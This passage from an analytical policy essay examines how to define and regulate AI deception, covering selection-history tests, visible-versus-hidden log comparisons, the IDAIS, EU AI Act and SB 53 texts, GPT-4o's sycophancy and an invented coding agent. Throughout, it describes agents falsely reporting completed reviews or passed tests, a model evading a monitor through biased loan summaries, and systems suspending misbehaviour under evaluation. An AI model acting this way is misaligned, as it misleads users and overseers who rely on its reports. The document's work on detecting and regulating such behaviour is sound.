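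They point out that every statement misleads someone about something. A user who learns that a missing file crashed her program may wrongly infer that the rest of the program works. A highly capable model could predict some of these wrong inferences, so a ban on knowingly giving misleading information would cover everything it wrote. Limiting the ban to statements that mislead people about everything would leave nothing banned.

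Suppose a teacher tells her class that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. The picture is wrong, but it prepares the pupils for a better one. Another teacher uses the same words to manipulate his pupils. Both classes end up with the same false beliefs and the teachers differ only in motive, yet we would call only the second teacher deceptive.

This is a strong argument against counting false beliefs, but the selection-history test counts only those that led to a reward. An evaluator who prefers the planetary picture because a beginner can follow it has made no mistake, but the reward is mistaken if she prefers it because she thinks atoms look like that. The test can therefore treat identical statements differently, but it still doesn't detect a motive. A model could have a high error share for its statements about atoms simply because its evaluators knew little physics.

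### Four conditions

A drafter who accepts the argument could keep the test but add conditions that tend to accompany a motive to mislead:

- The output misleads someone now.
- The falsehood matters to the evaluator's decision.
- The person misled is a developer or overseer.
- The behaviour is more common where the evaluator can't check it.

| Condition | Fluent, correct explanation | Confident claim | Flattery | False test report |
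|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads now | No | If firmer than the evidence allows | If the user believes it | Yes |
| Matters to the decision | No | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
| Misleads a developer or overseer | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually |
| More common when unchecked | No | Possibly | Unclear | Yes, in the example below |

Because an output must now mislead to count as deceptive, the correct explanation doesn't count, whatever its training history. The functional definitions from biology give the same result. Inspectors can also apply this requirement without training records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. They compared each final response with the record of what the agent had opened, so they didn't have to infer intent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least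 one file from which the agent hadn't seen a single distinctive line. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

A report can be false even when the work behind it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so it hadn't done what the developer asked. That may have been an honest mistake, so this condition doesn't separate deception from error.

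A firm tone misleads only if it goes beyond what the model has reason to assert, so confidence needs to be measured more carefully. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares the probability models state for a claim with how firmly they assert and would defend it. When models gave deceptive answers, they reported low belief in them but still argued persuasively. Preference training easily increased firmness but had less effect on reported belief. An inspector could check the assistant's confident claims for the same gap between reported belief and firmness.

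Whether a falsehood matters depends on what the listener does with it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a listener who takes the action with the highest expected reward, given her beliefs. Her best action probably stays the same if the assistant says the tests took 40 seconds when they took 50, but she may release broken code if it says they passed when it never ran them. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files under review and found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so the false claim matters to a reader deciding whether to rely on the review.

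The restriction to developers and overseers excludes most flattery. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a reason for a similar restriction. Developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and adjust its training, but a system that strategically deceives its overseers might also subvert their measurements. This justifies treating the deception of overseers as especially serious, but it is a weaker reason to permit the deception of patients or shoppers. Smith and colleagues don't play down the importance of preventing other kinds of deception.

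It can also be hard to say who counts as an overseer. A customer who delegates a programming task both uses the assistant and supervises its work, and the assistant's report may be the only account she reads. In one case that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent's log read "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a definite answer that no valid source supported. A rule would have to specify whether a nurse who had assigned that search was an overseer or only a user.

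### Comparing visible and hidden logs

To test whether a behaviour is more common when the evaluator can't check it, an inspector could give the assistant the same 1,000 tasks twice, telling it in one round that the evaluator will see the full log of its commands and in the other that the evaluator will see only its final message. The inspector keeps the logs from both rounds and uses them to score every report. The results here are invented.

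| Behaviour | Logs visible | Logs hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reports that a task is complete | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| Writes fluent prose | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

Chance could move the first difference by about 2.3 points either way and the second by about 1.9. Whether the evaluator can check clearly affects false reports but not fluency. By this comparison, fluency therefore doesn't count as deceptive, and no one has to re-judge old rewards or calculate an error share. The inspector needs only the working model, not the training records.

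Some evidence suggests that reports can depend on how people check them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a simulated agent reported which factors had influenced an answer, choosing the report with the best expected score. It left out 36.9% of the factors when the chance of a check depended on what it reported, but reported everything truthfully when the checks were independent of the report. Language models shown the rewards in a table also switched from leaving factors out to reporting truthfully. But an explicit table makes the incentive unusually plain, and the result doesn't show how often ordinary assistants respond this way.

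### Three objections to the comparison

An assistant can have innocent reasons to express more or less confidence depending on what the evaluator can see. If she can see the log, the assistant may write "one warning, see line 40" and let her judge whether the warning matters. If she can't, the assistant has to tell her whether it matters, so its message will sound more definite.

False reports can have innocent causes too. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models tools that always returned unusable results. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool hadn't supplied or invented an excuse for not answering. They then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state before answering whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the rate fell to 0.87%. If the visible log contained a similar status line, that might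 explain the whole difference between 2% and 14%.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on AI scheming for neglecting such alternatives. They recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. They ask researchers to include control conditions and to state what a more mundane explanation would predict. Here, the inspector could add a round in which she hides something irrelevant to the task, such as an unrelated file. If confidence rises just as much, the evaluator's inability to check the work isn't the reason.

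A second weakness is that this condition misses a habit of misleading people uniformly. An assistant that made false reports in 14% of cases whether or not the logs were visible would show no difference. The condition would probably also miss the robot hand that blocked the camera, since the hand had no way of responding to a second camera, yet it is the clearest example of what the selection-history test was meant to catch. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that in simulated customer service, the customer's initial trust had little effect on how often models lied, though it strongly affected whether the lies succeeded. Trusting someone isn't the same as being unable to check, but the result suggests that how often models lie doesn't always depend on the listener.

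Finally, someone must still decide how large a difference counts. False reports rise from 2% to 14%, which is 12 points, or sevenfold. Suppose the assistant also makes true reports of completion in 80% of cases in both rounds. If the inspector groups all completion reports into one behaviour type, they rise from 82% to 94%, which is still 12 points but only a factor of 1.15. A limit stated in points is therefore harder to evade by diluting false reports with true ones. But a rise from 0.1% to 4% counts as small in points, even though the behaviour has become forty times as common.

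Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a fixed margin for a related purpose. To show that two conditions had the same effect, the paper required the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie within 0.05 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a five-point margin, the inspector could easily declare fluency unaffected after 1,000 tasks per round. After 100 tasks, chance alone could move the difference by about six points, so the inspector couldn't declare fluency unaffected even if the two rates were identical. A drafter would still have to justify choosing five points.

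### False denials and false admissions

Shkolnikov worries that people infer a deceptive mechanism from an output that only looks deceptive. He imagines a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and one to decide whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the machine makes the trade and denies it, but nothing in the machine selects the denial because denials mislead people.

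He proposes comparing two kinds of falsehood to test whether the advantage of misleading someone contributes to a false answer. A false denial protects the gains of a trading system that used an illegal tip, but a false admission brings no such advantage to a system that didn't trade. A system that is simply inaccurate might make both errors, so if a system tends to make only the false denial, that is evidence that the advantage plays a part.

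For the coding assistant, the inspector could compare how often it claims to have run tests that it didn't run with how often it denies running tests that it did. If the rates were 14% and 1%, the pattern would suggest more than carelessness. Unlike the comparison of logs, this comparison can catch an assistant that makes false reports whether or not anyone can check them. But the assistant may favour the phrase for success because it learned from far more messages announcing success than failure. Shkolnikov similarly objects to another study's inference of deceptive intent from lopsided errors that ordinary limits on ability might explain.

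His experiments didn't settle whether the payoff matters. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a story in which a trading system called Alpha buys shares after a tip about a merger. He varied whether concealing the tip would keep or lose the gains, but the models failed his checks on whether they had registered those consequences. The comparison of false denials with false admissions therefore remains a proposal without experimental confirmation.

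Changing what Alpha's manager, Amy, knew about the tip gave a clearer result. She either already knew about it or knew only what Alpha reported. When the scenario didn't involve money, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen if Amy didn't already know. This resembles the comparison of visible and hidden logs, because a false answer can't mislead someone who already knows the truth. But the effect depended heavily on how Amy's question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, and 8 points and 1 point with negative wording. An inspector should try several wordings before she relies on any difference. A follow-up experiment on what Amy believed was inconclusive.

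Shkolnikov measured the probability that each model assigned to the truthful and the concealing answer before the software picked one. Because that pick is partly random, a model can produce a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. Some of the coding assistant's 2% of false reports could have arisen this way, which is another reason to compare rates rather than judge single outputs.

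He also separates a deceptive strategy from its origin. A person who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. In his last experiment, one version of the prompt told Alpha to protect its gains and explained that naming the source would forfeit them. Another version added a tactic, describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models didn't fully make up for the missing tactic when given only a goal and a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment. He adds that even without a tactic in the prompt, the model may have learned one from its training data.

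The selection-history test covers only one kind of origin, reinforcement through evaluators' mistakes. An assistant might have copied the habit of covering up failures from human-written text, without any such mistake reinforcing it. Its error share would be zero, though its reports could mislead people just as badly.

### Reflexes and plans

Smith and colleagues divide deception into levels, following Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 scheme for animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect can't stop looking like a stick, so its deception is *passive*. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, so its deception is *conditioned*. Deception is *complex* when someone acts because of the effect on another's mind, as when a poker player bluffs.

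Smith and colleagues' example of learned, conditioned deception fits the selection-history test almost perfectly. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The owner rewarded the whining because of a false belief, so the error share could be close to 100%. But the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned response.

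Mistaken rewards would probably produce conditioned deception, whereas Smith and colleagues want a detector for complex deception, which they consider more dangerous. A prohibition limited to complex deception would not cover false reports that an assistant makes by habit. A developer could admit that thousands of such reports had misled its customers without breaching the rule.

Comparing visible and hidden logs doesn't distinguish the two levels either. An assistant could reason that nobody will find out, or it could have learned a reflex to announce success whenever the log is hidden. Smith and colleagues discuss a similarly ambiguous case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself that made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of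 nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about applicants of some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say only further investigation could determine which it was.

To investigate, they recommend changing what the model believes about its situation in several closely related ways. The inspector could hide the log but tell the assistant that a colleague watched the tests run, or leave it visible but say that nobody will read it. An assistant that responds to what people can find out should change its reports accordingly, while one with a simple reflex should respond only to whether the log is visible. The inspector also has to establish that the assistant believed what she told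 it.

### Which conditions keep the test historical

A selection-history test can also require that an output misleads now, or that it misleads an overseer. The inspector still looks for mistaken rewards, but the test covers fewer outputs. The test still needs a threshold for the error share or a but-for rule, because neither condition measures how much the mistakes contributed.

A test based on training history already requires that the falsehood mattered to the evaluator, because her reward was mistaken only if the truth would have changed her choice. Requiring that it also matter to the person reading the output today adds a new condition, because that person may care about different facts. For example, a tester who saw the code run wouldn't have needed a truthful report, but a customer might.

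The comparison of logs, the comparison of false denials with false admissions, and the test with a sceptical listener all replace the historical test, because they examine what the trained model does now. An assistant that learned from novels to hide failures could fail all three without receiving any mistaken rewards. The robot hand could pass the comparison of visible and hidden evidence even after hundreds of mistaken rewards.

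Lang and colleagues suggest a way to base the comparison on training again. Their reference model is, loosely, the model that would have resulted without some intervention, which in their analysis is limiting what the evaluator sees. An inspector could train one copy of the assistant with evaluators who see the logs and another with evaluators who see only the final messages. If false reports appeared in 2% of the first copy's answers and 14% of the second's, with both copies working under the same conditions, the evaluators' limited view would be the likely cause. This test would also catch the robot hand, since evaluators with a second camera would have no reason to reward it. Lang and colleagues count only errors about how valuable the work is to the evaluator, so their version leaves out falsehoods that she doesn't care about.

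In an easier version, the inspector repeats the comparison of visible and hidden logs on copies saved before and after preference training. If the difference grew from 2 points to 12, something in that stage probably caused the increase. The inspector would still need the list of mistaken rewards to find out whether they caused it.

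## Writing the standard into a prohibition and deciding cases

Several legal and diplomatic texts already address deception by AI systems, but none of the three main ones makes training history a condition of breach. Each instead limits its scope by whom the system misleads, what it misleads them about, or how much harm must follow.

### The operative words of three texts

The shortest is a clause in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. Senior scientists agreed to the statement in Beijing in 2024. Under the clause, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the statement's other red lines. Those cover unapproved self-copying and self-improvement, undue gains in power, help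 with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

The clause applies whatever the reason a system misleads people, so an inspector would not need to examine the system's motives or training. It covers only certain audiences and subjects, which excludes an assistant that flatters a user or falsely tells a customer that tests passed. The word "consistently" excludes an isolated misunderstanding, but the clause doesn't specify how often a system must mislead people. The clause is otherwise very broad because it forbids even the ability to mislead. A system that could hide its capabilities from regulators would violate it even if it never did so.

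Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using a system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission gives its reading in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and includes systems that deceive without any human intending it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had instead recommended a definition that requires intention.

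The guidelines mention training only to explain how a system might learn to manipulate or deceive. The Commission writes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them, or because "reinforcement learning from human feedback can be 'gamed'". It may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. An authority doesn't have to prove how the system learned either kind of technique. Even a system trained with thousands of mistaken rewards doesn't breach the prohibition unless it also meets the conditions about behaviour and harm.

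Training history could still help decide whether a falsehood is incidental. The Commission accepts that a generative system may fall outside the prohibition if it presents false information "incidentally", for example by making something up. This applies particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health and elections. The passage includes no measure of what is incidental, but an error share could serve as one. If nine in ten of the rewards for a falsehood depended on evaluators believing it, it would be hard to call the falsehood incidental.

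Other conditions narrow the prohibition further. The technique must lead someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", which is a but-for test applied to the user's decision instead of to training. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, so misleading a developer's paid evaluators during training isn't itself a breach. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites these fines as a reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

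California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report instead of imposing a ban. A developer must notify a state office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". One such incident is a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. "To subvert" could describe a purpose or a result, but neither reading requires anyone to find out how the model learned the technique.

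| | IDAIS-Beijing | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to be the target | Designers or regulators | Anyone whose decision the technique distorts | The frontier developer |
| Main limit | Only misunderstandings about other red lines | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Does training history matter? | No | Not required, but could help identify incidental falsehoods | No |
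| Consequence | None in law | Prohibition and fines | A report to the state |

International work on deception has continued since then. IDAIS's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai addressed the risks of AI deception and called for urgent cooperation between countries, according to its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. A Scientific Advisory Board brief, summarised by the United Nations University, calls for shared evaluation standards and suggests more truthful training methods, but warns that systems may adapt to such measures. Shared standards would let two inspectors compare their error shares. The most recent IDAIS declaration concentrates on other dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises it as a call for states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological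 misuse.

### What a broad test costs

A drafter who wants to catch deception that these texts leave out will be tempted to write a broader test. Suppose an authority examines 1,000 behaviour types, of which 20, or 2%, are really deceptive. Its test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It therefore produces 18 correct findings and 196 wrong ones, and the share of its findings that are correct is

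18 / (18 + 196) ≈ 8%

The test catches deception at a respectable rate, but most of its findings of deception are wrong. There are 49 innocent types for every deceptive one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false findings than true ones.

| Test | Deceptive types caught, out of 20 | Others wrongly flagged, out of 980 | Findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-contribution standard | 20 | 974 | 2% |
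| Broad test | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Strict test | 12 | 10 | 55% |

*The first row assumes 100 rewards per type, 5% of them mistaken. The strict test catches 60% of deceptive types and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.*

Nobody has measured what share of behaviour types are deceptive, and the reliability of the broad test's findings depends heavily on that share. If 20% were deceptive instead of 2%, about 53% of the findings would be correct.

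The strict test misses eight deceptive types, six more than the broad test, but makes 186 fewer wrong findings. The broad test is therefore better only if one missed case does more damage than 31 wrong findings. That may be true where a model hides its ability to help build a biological weapon. It is much less plausible where the missed behaviour is an exaggerated claim about a restaurant and each wrong finding forces a developer to withdraw a product. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines as specific boundaries and doesn't intend them to cover every kind of undesirable behaviour, which also favours the strict test.

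The any-contribution standard, in the first row of the table, can also make enforcement arbitrary. Suppose ten developers all breach it and the authority can pursue only one of them each year. Since all ten broke the rule, the authority will choose on some other basis, such as a rival's complaint, a newspaper story or a minister's dislike of the company. The developer it picks has no defence, but can truthfully say that the other nine did the same thing.

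The problem is worse between countries. Each government can correctly accuse the other's developers of deception, and can expect the same accusation in return. It can also hold the accusation back until an unrelated dispute about trade or chips. Such a finding doesn't help anyone identify which systems mislead people. Choosing cases by lot would prevent favouritism but punish developers at random.

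### A rule in two stages

A broad test does little damage if it only starts an investigation. The drafter can therefore use a low threshold to decide which behaviour types to look at, and a more demanding test to decide which are in breach. The operative part of such a rule might read:

1. The authority may open an inquiry into a behaviour type that misleads people now if more than 10% of the wins in a random sample were mistaken, or if it receives a documented complaint.
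2. The developer is in breach if training would not have reinforced the behaviour had a fully informed evaluator judged every comparison.
3. The developer is also in breach if the behaviour is at least five percentage points more common when the evaluator can't check it, and no innocent difference between the two conditions explains the gap.

The authority can apply the 10% threshold to its best estimate, since sampling uncertainty at this stage leads at worst to an unnecessary inquiry. Complaints have to be a separate way to start an inquiry, because a habit copied from human-written text could have an error share of zero. Anyone can already complain to the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

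Suppose the first stage works like the broad test above and opens inquiries into 18 deceptive types and 196 others. If the second stage confirms 80% of the deceptive types and 2% of the others, the authority will make about 14 correct findings and 4 wrong ones. Nearly four-fifths of its findings will be correct, and it will catch more deceptive types than the strict test did, but it will have to conduct 214 inquiries.

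This result depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the re-judges wrongly think that confident answers are usually false, a list of mistakes based on their judgements will mislead the authority at both stages. If the second stage confirmed half of the innocent types for that reason, only 13% of its findings would be correct. The authority could use new re-judges for the second stage, or use the comparison of checkable and uncheckable conditions, which doesn't depend on a list of mistaken rewards.

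That comparison also covers a case in the Commission's guidelines, in which a system learns to recognise when it is under evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The but-for finding covers the robot hand that blocked the camera, which behaves the same way whoever is watching. A rule that accepts either finding covers both cases, but an error in either finding is then enough to prohibit an innocent behaviour. If each finding is wrong for 2% of innocent types, independently of the other, wrongful findings roughly double from 4 to 8. A drafter who considers that too many for a rule that leads to withdrawal could require both findings, but the rule would then not cover the robot hand.

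### Who has to prove what

The developer holds most of the evidence for a but-for finding, including the preference records, the weights given to different reward signals, and copies of the model from each stage of training. Contractors may know what the evaluators could see when they judged the outputs. For a coding assistant, some of the most useful evidence is on customers' computers, in logs of the commands the assistant ran.

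One response is to put the whole burden of proof on the developer. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement from IDAIS's 2024 meeting in Venice, under which developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems won't cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. For a capability such as self-copying, a developer can at least run tests. Under a test based on training history, the developer would have to clear every type of behaviour its model has, which the any-contribution standard would make impossible.

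Splitting the burden seems fairer. The authority would have to show that the behaviour misleads people now and that its error share is above the threshold. The developer would then have to show that training would have reinforced the behaviour anyway, much as in the same-decision defence. The authority would still have to prove that a behaviour is more common when nobody can check it, because proving this requires only access to the working model.

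In the example, this division would still make developers defend 196 innocent types of behaviour to expose 18 deceptive ones, or about eleven innocent types for each deceptive one. That burden is tolerable only if the defence takes little work. A single retraining run on corrected choices can cover all of one developer's behaviour types, and a developer whose behaviour won by a wide margin should be able to rely on its ledger instead.

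A rule about evaluators' mistakes also gives developers a reason not to look for them. Suppose two developers each train on 20,000 choices, of which 12% are mistaken. One re-judges 2,000 of them after training and finds 240 mistakes. The other checks nothing and records none. If an inspector relies on the developers' own records, the developer that checked looks worse.

California's reporting duty creates a similar incentive, because the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that keeps no logs of what its model does internally may never discover one. The Commission's guidelines are better in this respect because the relevant factors include whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate preventive measures. A provider therefore gains little by staying ignorant.

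A drafter can weaken the incentive in several ways. The authority can choose the sample and pay for the re-judging, so that the result doesn't depend on how diligent the developer was. Mistakes that the developer finds and corrects before training shouldn't count, since they never reinforced anything. If the developer finds mistakes after training, the rule can allow a fixed period to report them and retrain without a penalty.

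The rule must also require developers to keep the evidence. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. A prohibition based on training history would need a similar duty to keep comparisons, evaluators' instructions, copies of the model, and logs, whether or not evaluators could see them.

The authority then has to decide how to treat missing records. Suppose a behaviour had 300 wins but the developer has kept records of only 150, of which 15 were mistaken. Ignoring the missing half gives an error share of 10%, but rewards a developer for destroying the worst records. Treating every missing win as mistaken gives 55%, but could penalise a developer that deleted conversations because users asked it to. The authority should probably treat missing wins as mistaken only if the developer destroyed the records in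 breach of its duty. If the developer had a lawful reason for deleting them, the surviving records are the best guide, unless they are an obviously selective sample.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

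The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

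In this case the evaluators included users who gave ratings. When a user gives a thumbs-up to empty praise of his business plan, the rating looks the same whether he believed the praise (a mistaken reward) or only enjoyed it (a matter of taste). OpenAI's account doesn't establish which was more common.

Under the but-for standard, a behaviour is deceptive if training would not have reinforced it without the evaluators' error. Suppose the primary signal takes 2 points away from a flattering answer and users' ratings add 3, so that training reinforces flattery by a net 1 point. If half of the ratings' effect came from users who believed false praise, correcting their beliefs would remove 1.5 points. Training would then discourage flattery, so the behaviour would count as deceptive. If only a fifth came from such users, the correction would remove 0.6 points. Training would still reinforce flattery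 by 0.4 points, so the behaviour would not count as deceptive.

OpenAI's choice of weights also matters, because the same mistaken ratings might have done no harm with a stronger primary signal. Giving a signal too little weight isn't an evaluator's mistake. But if the flattery required both the weak primary signal and the mistaken ratings, both were still but-for causes.

Some of the missing evidence may exist. OpenAI says it often tests small training changes separately before combining them, so it may have kept one copy of the model trained with the ratings and another trained without them. Comparing the two would show the ratings' overall effect. To isolate the effect of the mistaken ratings, an inspector would have to re-judge a sample of the conversations behind them, ideally with the users' help, and retrain the model on the corrected ratings. She would also need to know how much weight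 OpenAI gave the ratings, and how often the model flattered users before and after the update.

The existing texts don't settle the case either. The model misled users about their own ideas, so the Beijing clause doesn't apply. Senate Bill 53 became law only that September, and it wouldn't have applied anyway. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so they missed the problem, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model subverted them.

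The AI Act is a closer fit. Its prohibitions had applied since February 2025, and "gamed" human feedback fairly describes what OpenAI thinks may have happened. An authority would still have to show that the flattery materially distorted someone's decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but reports no particular injury. The provider's precautions would count too. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but had released it after some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

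### A coding agent that reports tests it never ran

The second case is invented, so its records can be more complete. A customer asks a coding agent to repair a payment program. The agent can't install the testing software, but it changes the code anyway and reports that all 48 tests passed. The customer puts the program into service, and it charges some buyers twice.

The developer has kept 400 training comparisons in which one answer falsely claimed that tests had passed and the other admitted that the tests hadn't been run. The evaluators saw only the final messages and chose the false claim 300 times. Judges who re-evaluate the comparisons with access to the logs find that 270 of those 300 choices were mistaken, an error share of 90%.

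With praise for a user's plan, the but-for verdict depended on what the inspector put in place of each mistake, but here the false claim loses whichever option she chooses. It loses by 30 to 370 if she corrects the 270 mistaken wins, by 30 to 100 if she deletes those comparisons, and by about 92 to 308 if she replaces them with new comparisons that split in the same proportion as the sound ones. The corrected record would give the false claim a majority only if the re-judges were wrong about at least 171 of the 270.

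Suppose also that the agent makes false reports in 2% of tasks when the evaluator can see its logs and 14% when she can't, and that hiding an irrelevant file from her doesn't change the rate.

| Standard | GPT-4o's flattery | The agent's false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any contribution | Almost certainly deceptive | Deceptive |
| Proportional | Unknown without an error share | 90% of the maximum penalty |
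| Threshold of 15% or 50% | Unknown | Deceptive at both levels |
| But-for | Depends on why users approved | Deceptive |
| More common when unchecked | OpenAI reports no such comparison | Deceptive with a five-point limit |
| Two-stage rule | A complaint could open an inquiry, with an unknown result | Breach on both findings |

The agent counts as deceptive under every standard, so a drafter who cared only about cases like this one could choose whichever was easiest to apply. Yet two of the existing texts would not cover this case, because the agent misled a customer. The Beijing clause protects designers and regulators, and the Californian duty concerns deception of the developer. The result might change if the developer used the agent on its own monitoring software and the agent falsely reported that the safety tests had passed. Even then, California would require a report only if the incident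 demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the AI Act, the customer plausibly made a decision he would not otherwise have made, since he put the program into service because of the report. Whether the harm was significant depends on facts the story leaves out, such as how much money the buyers lost and whether they got it back. The developer might argue that the false report was incidental, but the 90% error share would make that hard to argue.

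A real inspector would probably also lack two sets of logs. She would need the agent's log from the customer's computer, because if a faulty testing program had displayed "48 passed", the agent would have repeated an error it couldn't detect, and its report would belong to a different behaviour type. She would also need the logs behind the old training comparisons, because no one can tell from the final messages alone which claims were false. If the developer had discarded those logs, the re-judges would be in the same position as the original evaluators and might believe the same reports.
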